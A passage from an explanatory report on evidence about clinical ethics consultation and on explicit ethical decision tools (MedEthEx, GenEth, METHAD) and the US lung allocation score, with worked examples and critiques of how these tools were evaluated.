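In all three trials, more patients died in the consultation group, though no single trial's difference was statistically significant. Pooling the trials gives a difference of about 6 percentage points, which is borderline significant, so "no difference in mortality" is less reassuring than it sounds. However, this simple calculation leaves out the fourth trial in the Cochrane review, and the difference may well be due to chance. Even a real difference would not necessarily count against consultation, because patients can die when doctors respect their wish to stop life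 support.

Published reviews have generally found no effect on deaths. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, a review of other reviews, cites one analysis in which ethics consultation shortened intensive care by 1.21 days on average and left mortality unchanged. A second analysis, which also included other kinds of help for people making decisions on a patient's behalf, found that stays were about two days shorter among patients who died but unchanged among all patients. The comparison of all patients is more trustworthy because it keeps the randomised groups intact.

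### What the consultants contributed

If consultation did shorten some patients' treatment, the trials cannot show which part of it did so. The consultants gave information, brought people together and sometimes suggested what to do. In *Do we understand the intervention?*, Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues (2019) contrast this kind of service with an insulin injection, which is easy to standardise and which doctors know the workings of. They write that people in the field are confident that ethics support works but have said little about how.

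It is also unclear what counts as ethics consultation. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, a meta-analysis, lists both American trials under "palliative care consultations". Andereck's ethicist had a doctorate in bioethics and a clinical fellowship, but much of the work was explaining things, improving communication, dealing with emotional discomfort and raising the question of resuscitation. *Ethics Consults: The Talking Cure*, a commentary on an earlier study, describes that study's consultants as mediators and says there was "no ethicist ex machina" who told everyone what was right.

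METHAD and most tests of language models focus on the recommendation. But if the benefit of ethics consultation came from getting a family and a medical team to talk, a program that gave the same recommendation as the consultant might achieve nothing.

### Satisfaction, consensus and whether the advice was right

The Cochrane review's main outcomes, chosen in advance, were whether people felt less torn about the decision, whether staff felt less moral distress, whether patients took part in decisions, and patients' quality of life. None of the four trials measured any of these directly. The closest measure was Chen's count of consensus, and the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as very low.

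Studies without a control group mostly ask people whether they liked the service. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees* (Crico, Sanchini and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 29 studies and found no standard tool for measuring how well a committee works. A third of the studies used satisfaction as an indicator, and nearly all of those reported positive views from users. Doctors took part in twelve studies and committee members in eight, but only three invited patients or families. *Outcomes of clinical ethics support near the end of life* also found mostly positive survey results, but the surveys often had weak methods and little justification for the outcomes they used.

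In Schneiderman's trial, 87% of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives interviewed said the consultations were helpful. Such figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Andereck and colleagues provided one by asking people in both groups to rate the care. Among doctors and nurses, 86% gave one of the top two ratings when an ethicist was involved and 81% when none was. Among patients and their representatives, 75% did so with an ethicist and 84% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the high ratings in the group without an ethicist show that a service could easily be credited with satisfaction that people would have felt anyway.

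*Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest review of outcomes, covering 48 studies. Thirty-one reported on quality, including satisfaction and usefulness. Twenty-three covered the process, such as whether a consultation helped people reach a consensus, and 19 covered clinical factors. Few used validated measures, and Bell and colleagues note that people in the field still disagree about what a good outcome would be.

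An older proposal was to measure satisfaction, education, the resolution of conflicts, and "ethicality", meaning whether what happened was ethically right. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no study had reported an instrument for measuring ethicality. They also explained that satisfaction is a poor substitute, because a doctor may be pleased with a consultant simply for taking the doctor's side, and a family may resent excellent advice that was not what they wanted.

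Good advice can score worse than bad advice on the usual measures, as in the case of the woman with the bleeding ulcer. If her doctors respect her refusal of a transfusion, she may die within a day. She would then count as a death in a trial, and her relatives might be furious with the consultant. If the doctors follow bad advice and transfuse her against her will, and she recovers, she would count as a survivor and her family might well be more satisfied.

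Bell and colleagues suggest that one outcome can still be more defensible than another if it fits the patient's lasting values, or if it avoids harms that patients and clinicians agree are bad. Researchers could compare the care patients received with the care they had said they wanted. This would work reasonably well for the woman with the ulcer, but less well for a newborn or for someone who never expressed a view.

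Some services ask an outside ethicist to review their case reports. Yoon, Ong and colleagues (2020) list this among many methods in *Evaluating assessment tools of the quality of clinical ethics consultations*, which covers 104 articles. They call the existing assessments piecemeal, with no minimum standard. Reviewing case reports at least examines the advice itself, but it compares one ethicist's opinion with another's, so its value depends on how much ethicists agree.

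### How far consultants agree

The simplest way to test whether ethics consultants agree is to give several of them the same case. Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking surveyed ethics consultants in 1993 about life-prolonging treatment for patients in a persistent vegetative state, who are awake but unaware of anything. *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (Fox, Daskal and Stocking, 2007) was a follow-up survey. Both surveys covered only this condition, so even complete agreement would not show that consultants agree about cases involving Jehovah's Witnesses or newborns. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues observed ethics committees discussing cases, but Crico and colleagues list this as a study of how committees deliberate, which is a different question from how often they reach the same conclusion.

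*Clinical Ethics Consultation* (Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues, 2008) is a small study that shows in detail how experts can come to disagree. A physician and an ethicist from each of two countries, the United States and Japan, considered the case of a 92-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who could not swallow and kept pulling out her nasal feeding tube. Her doctors wanted to put a tube through the wall of her abdomen. Her daughter-in-law, who had looked after her, did not want any more invasive treatment. Her grandson, who lived abroad, would accept the tube if it kept her from starving.

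The American pair recommended comfort care only, and wanted the staff to try again to reach the grandson. The Japanese pair recommended that specialists explore ways of feeding the patient by mouth, with a drip as well. They saw no need to contact the grandson, because they thought the daughter-in-law should speak for the patient.

This disagreement was partly about medical facts, partly about law and partly about values. The American physician cited evidence that tube feeding does not help people with late-stage Alzheimer's, while the Japanese physician thought active feeding might give such a patient two or three more years. American law firmly protects the refusal of treatment, including refusals by someone acting for the patient, and the Americans thought the grandson had a stronger legal claim to that role. Japanese law on ending treatment was unclear. The Japanese physician also thought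 it important to keep a patient alive if her family wished it, even if she had little awareness left, and the American physician called this pointless.

The study had only four people and one case, so it cannot give an agreement rate for consultants to compare with the kappa of 0.55 that Mitsuyama and colleagues found among language models. It does show that such a rate would be hard to interpret, since consultants with identical moral views could still give different advice if they live under different laws. An explicit tool that learns its weights from ethicists' verdicts, as METHAD did, would build all these differences into its weights without separating them.

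The two physicians chose a treatment from the written description alone, but the two ethicists found it hard to decide because they wanted more information. After discussing the case, each pair agreed on a joint recommendation. In a real consultation, the ethicists could have asked the family, so written cases may make consultants look more hesitant or more divided than they are in practice.

There is even less evidence on whether consultants would give the same advice if they saw the same case twice. Hospital records are little help because, as Schmitz and colleagues point out, exactly the same ethical question rarely comes up again. A researcher would have to give consultants the same written case a second time, after long enough for them to have forgotten it.

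### Giving a recommendation or helping people reach their own

All four experts in Nagao's study wanted the family and the staff to reach a consensus. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the main professional body in the United States, favours this approach and calls it "ethics facilitation". The consultant helps the people involved find a solution within widely accepted ethical limits, and may also make a recommendation.

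People disagree about whether ethics consultants should make recommendations. Supporters say that other medical specialists give advice when a doctor consults them, and that advice is the best way to secure a good outcome for the patient. Critics doubt that anyone has the expertise to justify making recommendations. They also worry that a recommendation marks one side of a conflict as the loser.

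The service in Aachen made recommendations only on request, so its records show when people asked for them. Consultations requested by doctors ended in a recommendation 62% of the time, compared with 26% for those requested by anyone else. The figure was 72% when no relatives attended and 47% when they did. Recommendations were somewhat less likely when there was a conflict between people, which fits the critics' view that a verdict is not much use for resolving conflicts.

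Wards that held regular ethics rounds, in which the team discussed the ethical side of each patient's care, asked for recommendations less often than other wards (43% versus 63%). Schmitz and colleagues suggest that the rounds may teach staff to handle ethical questions themselves. The rounds may not be the cause, because the wards also differed in other ways and the data come from one hospital.

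The service would also have stepped in if a meeting had produced a plan clearly incompatible with accepted ethical principles, but no meeting did so in eleven years. Either the staff and families at Aachen never proposed such plans, or the facilitators steered them away from those plans during the meetings.

Software that returns a verdict could therefore replace only part of this work, mainly the part that doctors ask for. Some recommendations are about treatment, such as withholding resuscitation. Others are about what to do next, such as finding an absent son or daughter who may know what the patient would have wanted. A tool that scores one proposed treatment can't give the second kind of advice. A language model could, although a person would still have to contact the relative.

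### Practice, training and oversight

The consultants in the trials were unusually well qualified. Those in Taipei all had doctorates and more than ten years of clinical training, and took over 20 hours of ethics courses a year. In the national survey by Fox and colleagues, about 41% of the people who did consultations in US hospitals had learned without formal supervision from an experienced colleague. The trials' results may therefore not apply to a typical service.

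Many consultants also get little practice. Fourteen per cent of the services handled no cases in the year before the survey. The median was 32 cases in hospitals with at least 500 beds and one case in hospitals with fewer than 100, which make up half of all US general hospitals. If software can improve on human advice, it is more likely to do so in these small hospitals than in a large teaching hospital with a full-time ethicist.

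Services also vary in how thoroughly they investigate a case. Ninety-three per cent said they often or always read the patient's record, but only 70% said they often or always spoke one-to-one with the patient or family, and 63% said they often or always saw the patient. One informant at each hospital gave these answers, probably mostly from memory, so the true figures may be lower.

Only 19% of hospitals with an active ethics consultation service had a formal process for evaluating it, down from 28% in a similar survey around 2000. Of the hospitals that described their process, a quarter relied entirely on consultants reviewing their own past cases. Another 14% mentioned a quality review by an ethics expert from outside the service, or about 3% of all hospitals with an active service.

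## Prototypes with explicit rules and weights

Developers of explicit tools for clinical ethics usually collected ethicists' verdicts on particular cases and had a program search for a rule or a set of weights that reproduced those verdicts, rather than asking anyone to state moral weights. MedEthEx (2006) learned a rule this way, and METHAD (2022) learned weights. Both remain prototypes, and their developers tested them on very few cases.

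### MedEthEx and its four training cases

A philosopher and two computer scientists built MedEthEx, which Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. They had started with a simpler program, JEREMY, which applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person an action would affect, the user estimated how pleasant or unpleasant the effect would be, from 2 to −2, and how likely it was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. The team abandoned this theory because it can justify killing one person to save five. They kept the small scale of whole numbers and used it to score actions against duties of the kind Ross had listed.

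MedEthEx deals with one dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended, and the professional can only accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Each option gets a score for three duties. For non-maleficence, +2 means the option will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented. Beneficence is scored the same way for the patient's quality of life. For respect for autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the professional believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if she has doubts. For a decision to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand enough about the illness and the consequences of refusing. The decision must also be sufficiently free of outside pressure, such as a relative's demands or a lack of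 money, and of inner constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication or a fear that will probably pass.

The team trained the program on four cases.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm at stake | Benefit at stake | Fully autonomous? | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, because of long-held religious beliefs | Severe | Large | Yes | Accept |
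| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour that it is unsafe | None | Some | No | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Some | Some | No | Try again |
| Simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, apparently because he is depressed | None | Large | No | Try again |

For each case, the program subtracts one option's scores from the other's. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores −2, −2 and +2 on the three duties, and trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. Subtracting the second set from the first gives −4, −4 and +3. The program then uses inductive logic programming to search for if-then rules that hold in every correct example and in no incorrect one. The team made the incorrect examples by swapping the two options.

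The resulting rule has four clauses, each setting a minimum for the three differences. An option wins if it satisfies any one clause. Under the rule, a professional should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either lead to any harm or sacrifice a large benefit. Otherwise, she should accept it.

The woman with the bleeding ulcer gets the same scores as the patient who refused the antibiotic. One clause supports accepting a refusal if accepting scores at least 3 points higher on autonomy than trying again, whatever the scores on the other two duties, so MedEthEx recommends that her doctor accept the refusal. Suppose the doctor suspects her husband of pressuring her. Accepting then scores +1 on autonomy, its lead falls to 2, and no clause supports it. Trying again is 4 points ahead on non-maleficence and only 2 behind on autonomy, which satisfies another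 clause, so MedEthEx recommends talking to her again.

With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, only 18 cases are possible. The rule recommends accepting the refusal in 11 of them and trying again in 7. An auditor could check every recommendation MedEthEx can make in a few minutes, which is possible with almost no other adviser, human or artificial. In nine of the 18 cases the refusal is fully autonomous and the rule always accepts it, so users don't need software for those cases. Deciding whether a refusal is fully autonomous is the hard part, and MedEthEx leaves this largely to the user, although its design includes a questionnaire to help with the scoring.

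The rule also gave the answers the team considered right in the 14 cases not used to train it. The team took those answers, like the training verdicts, from the project's own ethicist and a well-known book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock.

### Whether weights could have done the same job

Anderson and colleagues write that giving each duty a weight would not have been expressive enough. Their four training cases are enough to prove this, at least for the scale they used. Let n, b and a be the weights on non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. To reproduce the verdicts, the weights must satisfy four conditions:

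- Antibiotic: 3a > 4n + 4b
- Symptom relief: 2a > 2b
- Chemotherapy: 2n + 2b > 2a
- Facial surgery: 4b > 2a

Doubling the chemotherapy condition gives 4n + 4b > 4a. Combined with the antibiotic condition, this implies 3a > 4a, so a must be negative. But the conditions for symptom relief and facial surgery together require a > b > a/2, which is possible only if a is positive, so no weights meet all four conditions.

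A different scale removes the problem. A refusal gets 13 points if it is fully autonomous and 3 if it is not. It loses 4 points for each level of harm and 2 for each level of benefit, and is accepted if the total is above zero. This scale gives the same answer as MedEthEx in all 18 cases. The original scale put a fully autonomous refusal only one point above a doubtful one, and no choice of weights could make that gap big enough. An ethics committee could therefore write this policy as a rule or as a points system, though the rule is easier to explain to a patient.

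### GenEth and its test against ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other dilemmas. The program starts without a list of duties. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, specifying which option is right and which features matter, and the program works out whether each feature should be increased or reduced. If two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. If both verdicts are correct, the ethicist must find another feature that distinguishes the cases or score the existing features on a finer scale.

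Kagan objected to adding up moral factors partly because he thought people generalise too quickly from one pair of cases. GenEth treats its rule as provisional and revises it when a new case contradicts it, although it can only learn from contradictions that someone thinks to enter. Revising rules in this way is useful for human committees too.

To test the program, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions in four areas: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. On all 28 questions, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program.

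One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from cases the program had been trained on. The result therefore mostly shows that outside ethicists tend to share the project's judgements, and is weaker evidence of how well the learned rules handle new cases.

The ethicists disagreed with MedEthEx most often about refusals of treatment, the dilemma it was built for. Anderson and Anderson comment that a machine is less likely to be used in such a sensitive area, and they think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. That restriction would rule out some of the cases that reach a hospital ethics service, but perhaps not most, because relatives and staff can be bitterly divided about a case that ethicists would find easy.

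### What METHAD asks

Meier and colleagues wanted METHAD to handle many kinds of dilemma. They thought that logical rules would handle matters of degree poorly, and that covering all the factors in real cases would require a long list of convoluted rules. They also rejected deep neural networks, which need far more examples and whose internal numbers have no readable meaning. They considered a fuzzy cognitive map a reasonable compromise.

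Its twenty inputs begin with the patient's current health, and the rest follow three of the four principles. For beneficence, the user enters how much the treatment might extend the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely each gain is, and what would happen without treatment. A slider records whether the patient cares more about living longer or living better. For non-maleficence, the user enters the possible losses, how likely they are, and how willing the patient is to take the risk.

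The autonomy questions cover the patient's age and capacity to make decisions, any advance directive (written instructions for a time when the patient can no longer decide), and anyone deciding on the patient's behalf. They also cover how closely the directive fits the present decision and how well the substitute decision-maker knows the patient's wishes. Capacity has four levels, from "not capable" to "fully capable", although doctors usually make a yes-or-no judgement. If nobody knows what the patient wanted, METHAD is supposed to rely on benefits and harms alone.

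METHAD does not take justice into account. Meier and colleagues explain that libertarians, communitarians, egalitarians and utilitarians have different ideas of a fair distribution of healthcare, and that national health systems differ accordingly. The British system, for example, gives a large role to the cost of each additional year of healthy life, while the American one traditionally leaves people to arrange their own cover. Including justice would have meant choosing one of these views, so METHAD considers only the individual patient and leaves the user to decide whether a treatment costs too much.

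Omitting distributive justice is reasonable for a first prototype, and Meier and colleagues say that it matters little in most individual consultations. But without it, the tool cannot help when two patients need the last intensive care bed. *Whom Should Be Saved?* (2021) addressed this kind of problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. It uses fuzzy logic to combine five ethical principles into one weight per patient, so that a patient who satisfies more of them is more likely to get scarce treatment.

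### How METHAD calculates its answer

METHAD's map contains 21 nodes joined by 54 weighted links. At least four nodes represent the three principles and the final recommendation. That leaves at most 17 for the twenty answers, so the program presumably combines some answers before they enter the map. For example, it might multiply the size of a possible gain by its likelihood.

Each node does the same arithmetic as the toy example, weighting and adding the values that feed into it and then applying the S-shaped function. The autonomy node can serve as an illustration, with invented weights of 1.5 on decisional capacity, 0.5 on being an adult and 2 on having an applicable advance directive. The woman with the ulcer is a fully capable adult who has no directive:

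total = 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2

new value = 1/(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88

The autonomy node then passes 0.88 along its own links, for example to a node for following the patient's preference. Once the values stop changing, the value of the output node is the advice.

The S-shaped function makes METHAD more flexible than a plain weighted sum. If the woman had no capacity, the total in the example would be 0.5 and the autonomy value would be 0.62, so capacity raises the value by 0.26. If she had a directive covering this exact decision, the value would be 0.92 without capacity and 0.98 with it, a rise of only 0.06. The effect of capacity therefore depends on whether there is a directive, which is roughly what a holist would want. But the form of this dependence comes from the shape of the curve, which nobody chose for moral reasons.

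The developers found the 54 weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with many random sets of weights and checks how closely each set reproduces the ethicists' answers. It then combines the best sets into new ones, makes occasional random changes, and repeats until the results stop improving.

### Where the right answers came from

Software that looks for tumours can learn from biopsy images that pathologists have labelled as healthy or abnormal, but there is no equivalent of a biopsy for moral verdicts. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) make a similar comparison in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, an editorial on METHAD. They write that a good decision in diagnostic imaging diagnoses cancer if and only if the patient has it.

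Meier and colleagues considered three substitutes. They rejected court rulings because law and ethics can diverge, and opinion surveys because the public could not take in enough detail about each case. They chose the kind of cases that come before ethics committees, and took them from seven published collections so that the habits of their own hospital would not dominate. Many of the books suggested an answer. Where they did not, the institute's ethics team supplied METHAD's "right answer" by judging what a committee would most likely have recommended.

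The developers also added copies of cases with a single value changed, such as the patient's capacity, so that the program could learn which facts mattered. This is a good way to teach a small program about interactions. It also gives the team's moral views more influence over the result, since the casebooks don't cover these variants.

### The test on 69 cases

The database had only 69 cases, too few to set many aside for testing, so the developers used three-fold cross-validation. They trained the program on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this for three different splits. Each split had the same mix of case types. Because the genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten models per split and averaged the results. They counted METHAD's output as approval of the treatment if it was 0.5 or higher.

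| Type of case | Cases | Agreement, training cases | Agreement, unseen cases | Average error, unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% | 0.25 |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% | 0.22 |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% | 0.23 |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% | 0.18 |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% | 0.32 |
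| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% | 0.17 |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% | 0.30 |
| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% | 0.23 |

METHAD's answers agreed with the ethicists' on 92% of the cases it had trained on and 75% of those it had not seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, its output differed from the ethicists' answer by an average of 0.11 on training cases and 0.23 on unseen ones. Agreement does not depend only on the size of this difference, so an output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the ethicists' answer is 0.6, while an output of 0.55 counts as right if their answer is 1.

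The drop from 92% to 75% would be expected if the program had partly memorised its examples. Unless the altered copies were in addition to the 69 cases, each model trained on only 46 (two thirds of 69), which is fewer than the number of weights it had to adjust. The result on unseen cases is the one that matters, because a hospital would use the tool on new patients.

The figure of 75% is itself quite uncertain. If the 69 cases were a random sample, the standard error would be:

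√(0.75 × 0.25 / 69) ≈ 0.052

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 65% to 85%. Training ten models per split does not narrow it, because all the models are tested on the same 69 cases. The results for individual types of case are much less certain. METHAD's 60% on futile treatment comes from nine cases, too few to distinguish it from the 50% expected by chance, and the 27% for mental health comes from three. The cases were also not a random sample. Textbook authors choose instructive cases, which may be clearer or stranger than those a committee usually sees.

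Meier and colleagues do not report how often the ethicists approved the treatment, so it is also hard to say how much better than chance 75% agreement is. If the ethicists and METHAD each approved half the treatments, 75% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.5. If each approved 80%, kappa would be about 0.22.

### Whether the test cases were really unseen

The altered copies are another reason to doubt the test results. If the case of a 10-year-old with leukaemia is in the test set, and a copy that differs only in the child's chance of recovery is in the training set, the program has practically been trained on the test case. A correct answer is then weak evidence of how it would handle a new patient. The usual precaution is to keep a case and all its copies in the same third of the data.

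Meier and colleagues say they balanced the splits by type of case, but they do not mention keeping copies together. It is also unclear whether the copies count among the 69. If they assigned cases and copies to the splits independently, a test case with one copy would have had about a two-in-three chance of having a near-duplicate in the training set, and one with two copies about an eight-in-nine chance. The 75% would then be too high as an estimate for new cases, though nobody could say by how much without the data.

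Copies among the 69 would also make the result less certain, because a case and its copy are not two independent tests. With only 35 original cases, for instance, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points instead of 10. Neither problem arises if the developers added copies only to the training sets and none of them were copies of test cases. According to the abstract of the technical companion paper, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022), the model approximates the ethicists' answers "fairly well".

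### Treating competent patients against their will

METHAD initially did badly on a type of case that most ethicists consider settled. When a competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood, its output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer. If the right answer is 0, an error above 0.5 leads METHAD to recommend the transfusion for the woman with the ulcer.

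The training cases caused this. In many of them, the ethicists recommended the treatment that promised a much longer life with few side effects. The genetic algorithm found weights that fit this pattern, and the few cases in which a refusal overrode everything else were not enough to correct them. A sum of benefits and wishes handles such cases poorly anyway, as the argument about refusals and requests showed.

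The developers responded by adding more altered cases in which autonomy decided the outcome, which seems to have helped. The 92% agreement on unseen refusals is METHAD's best result for any type of case. Its average error of 0.18 on these cases is hard to reconcile with errors of 0.3 to 0.6, so the 92% and 0.18 figures probably date from after the change. But near-duplicates in the test set would also have inflated METHAD's results most for refusals.

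MedEthEx had learned the same lesson from a single example, the antibiotic case. Its rule was then to accept any fully autonomous refusal, however much harm would follow. MedEthEx had an easier task, since the only alternative to accepting a refusal was another conversation with the patient, but the comparison shows an advantage of rules over trained weights. A rule can require that a competent refusal always be accepted, whereas extra training cases only make the right answer more likely, and a patient with an unusual combination of inputs might still get the wrong one.

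Meier and colleagues knew of such rules and give one as an example of the approach they decided against, namely that doctors should follow the preferences of a fully capable adult patient. They also write that doctors should normally follow a valid advance directive unconditionally. Their tool cannot guarantee that its advice follows either rule, although they could easily have added a check before the calculation.

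### Two people entering the same case

Like any tool with fixed weights, a trained version of METHAD always gives the same advice for the same inputs. But the genetic algorithm starts from random guesses, so training it twice on the same cases can produce different weights and sometimes different advice. The evaluation alone produced thirty versions. Adding training cases to correct an error, as the developers did for refusals, may also change the advice in unrelated cases. A hospital would need to record which version it used, as it would with a language model.

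Consistency between users is a separate problem, because MedEthEx's advice can depend on a single entry. If two doctors disagree only about whether the woman's pain makes her refusal less than fully autonomous, the program advises one to accept the refusal and the other to try again. It applies the same rules to both doctors, but the patient's treatment depends on which of them is on duty.

METHAD requires more entries, many of which are matters of opinion. The developers did not build in a standard quality-of-life questionnaire because each has different strengths and works best for particular illnesses. They also warn that outsiders often underestimate how good life is for people with disabilities, so they would like patients to help fill in the form, which unconscious patients cannot do.

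Nobody appears to have tested how much METHAD's output depends on who fills in the form. In the published evaluation, the developers translated the casebooks' stories into numbers themselves, so the 75% figure reflects METHAD's performance when its designers enter the numbers. A simple experiment would be to have ten clinicians independently fill in the form for the same written cases, then compare the outputs. The differences might be small, or they might be large enough to cancel any advantage over asking ten ethicists, and a hospital would want to know which before relying on the tool.

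The tool also ignores anything that the form leaves out. Meier and colleagues imagine a version that does not ask about possible losses in quality of life. It would learn to recommend any treatment that extended a consenting patient's life by enough, even if the patient spent the extra year in excruciating pain. The real form does ask about quality of life, but it has no box for the fact that a patient's daughter is on her way from abroad. A user can tell a language model this in one sentence, although the model may not give it the right weight.

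### Objections from other researchers

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published METHAD alongside a set of critical commentaries. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of the inputs are subjective, so the results will vary with the user. They also argue that the tool is biased towards treating patients because the output has no neutral midpoint, the calculation in effect counts consequences twice, and the developers removed fairness.

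The point about subjective inputs is the most damaging, since the published evaluation does not address it. The lack of a midpoint is less serious. METHAD does count a tie as approval, but an output of exactly 0.5 will be rare. The larger problem is that 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "treat", even though the first should probably count as "don't know". A hospital could fix this by counting any output between, say, 0.4 and 0.6 as no recommendation. Meier and colleagues say that the number itself helps users spot borderline cases.

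The charge of double counting is plausible but unproven. The questions about beneficence and non-maleficence both concern length and quality of life, one set covering gains and the other losses. Two of the three principles in the map are therefore about consequences, but the losses count against treatment, so the tool leans towards treatment only if its weights favour the gains. METHAD's early mistakes about competent refusals were at least in the direction that Coin and Dubljević predict. A better test would be to count how many of all METHAD's errors were recommendations for treatment that the ethicists opposed. The published results do not separate the errors in this way.

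Coin and Dubljević prefer a model that scores the person acting, the act and the consequences separately, from −2 to +2, with zero for missing information. At first, they would let software decide only when the three scores are all positive or all negative. This is a sensible precaution for their main example, a rescue robot, but in a hospital it would limit the software to cases that hardly anyone would bring to an ethics consultant.

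The other commentaries, whose titles and opening lines PhilArchive lists, were often just as critical. DeMarco and Ford, who had defended balancing with stated reasons, wrote one with Susannah Rose titled *Implicit Fuzzy Specifications, Inferior to Explicit Balancing*. A trained weight falls short of their standard, because the only reason for its value is that it reproduced the verdicts in the training cases. Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou called the tool "a technically sweet solution to a non-problem" in their title. Most American services handle few cases a year, so a shortage of advice may not be their main difficulty, although small hospitals with little practice could still use help.

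Meier and colleagues replied to the commentaries in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022). According to its abstract on PhilArchive, they divide the commentaries into criticisms of how they developed METHAD and doubts about whether hospitals should use such systems at all. They had already conceded a good deal on both points in their original article. They wrote there that the tool's reasoning will always be more opaque than a good discussion among ethicists, that people must be able to override or appeal its decisions, and that they do not intend anyone to use it unsupervised in the foreseeable future. In response to the worry that the tool imposes one country's values, they point out that users can add, remove or change nodes and links. For example, a hospital in a country where some minors may consent to treatment could delete the question about age.

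### What has happened since

Meier and colleagues wrote in 2022 that METHAD would need hundreds more cases to become reliable. With 500 independent cases, the margin of error on its agreement with ethicists would fall from about 10 percentage points to about 4, and each model would have several times as many training cases as weights. Such a dataset does not seem to exist. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (Meier and Hein, 2023) repeats the original design and reports no new results. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) still describes a program trained on 69 cases.

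Meier has since compared METHAD with ChatGPT and concludes that an ideal adviser would combine features of both. For example, a language model could read the patient's record and propose values for the twenty inputs, which a clinician could correct before METHAD calculated its answer. This might reduce the differences between users, or it might hide them if clinicians leave plausible values unchanged.

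## Explicit moral weights in national use: allocating donor lungs

No hospital appears to use an explicit tool routinely for moral advice at the bedside. The nearest working example is the score that ranks patients in the United States for lungs from deceased donors. It addresses who should get a scarce resource, the question METHAD left out. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's allocation rules, launched the score on 9 March 2023 and has changed it twice since.

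### How the score works

Under the old rules, the network sorted patients into 36 groups, partly by distance and blood type, and ranked them only within each group. Miller and Alcorn (2021) explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the briefing paper for the network's Board, that a very sick patient whose hospital was 251 nautical miles from the donor could not rank above a healthier one at 249 miles, because the boundary was at 250.

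The new score has no groups. Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 1 on each of eight attributes. A computer multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results, to a maximum of 100 points. The patient with the most points gets the first offer.

The formulas are in HRSA's *guide to calculating lung composite allocation score*, from the federal agency that oversees the network. The urgency rating depends on D, the number of days the patient would be expected to live during the next year without a transplant:

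rating = (25^(1 − D/365) − 1) / 24

This curve is steepest for patients who are close to death. Miller and Alcorn explain that a patient who can wait four days loses a quarter of her remaining chances each day, while a patient who can wait 100 days loses 1%. The rating for survival after a transplant rises in a straight line. It is the expected number of days alive in the first five years divided by 1,826, on the reasoning that every day of life counts the same for this purpose.

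Suppose two adults, Maria and Tom, are waiting when lungs from a type O donor become available. Maria is expected to live 180 days of the next year without a transplant and 1,300 days of the five years after one. She has type O blood, and her hospital is 800 nautical miles away. Tom is expected to live 250 and 1,500 days, respectively. He has type A blood, and his hospital is 100 miles away. They are the same height and have the same kind of lung disease, so they get equal height points, which the totals omit.

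| Attribute | Maximum before May 2026 | Maximum now | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25 | 23.6 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.6 | 16.8 | 19.4 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Height | 5 | 4.7 | equal | equal |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
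| Closeness to the donor | 10 | 15 | 6.8 | 13.2 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 32.3 | 34.6 |

Tom gets the first offer. Maria scores 2.3 points more than he does on urgency and 4.4 more on blood type, but 6.4 fewer on distance and 2.6 fewer on survival after a transplant.

Doctors who think the score is wrong for a patient can ask a review board for an exception on anything except distance. Nine reviewers consider each request. People can therefore override the score, but the patient's own doctor does not make that decision.

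### How the network chose the weights

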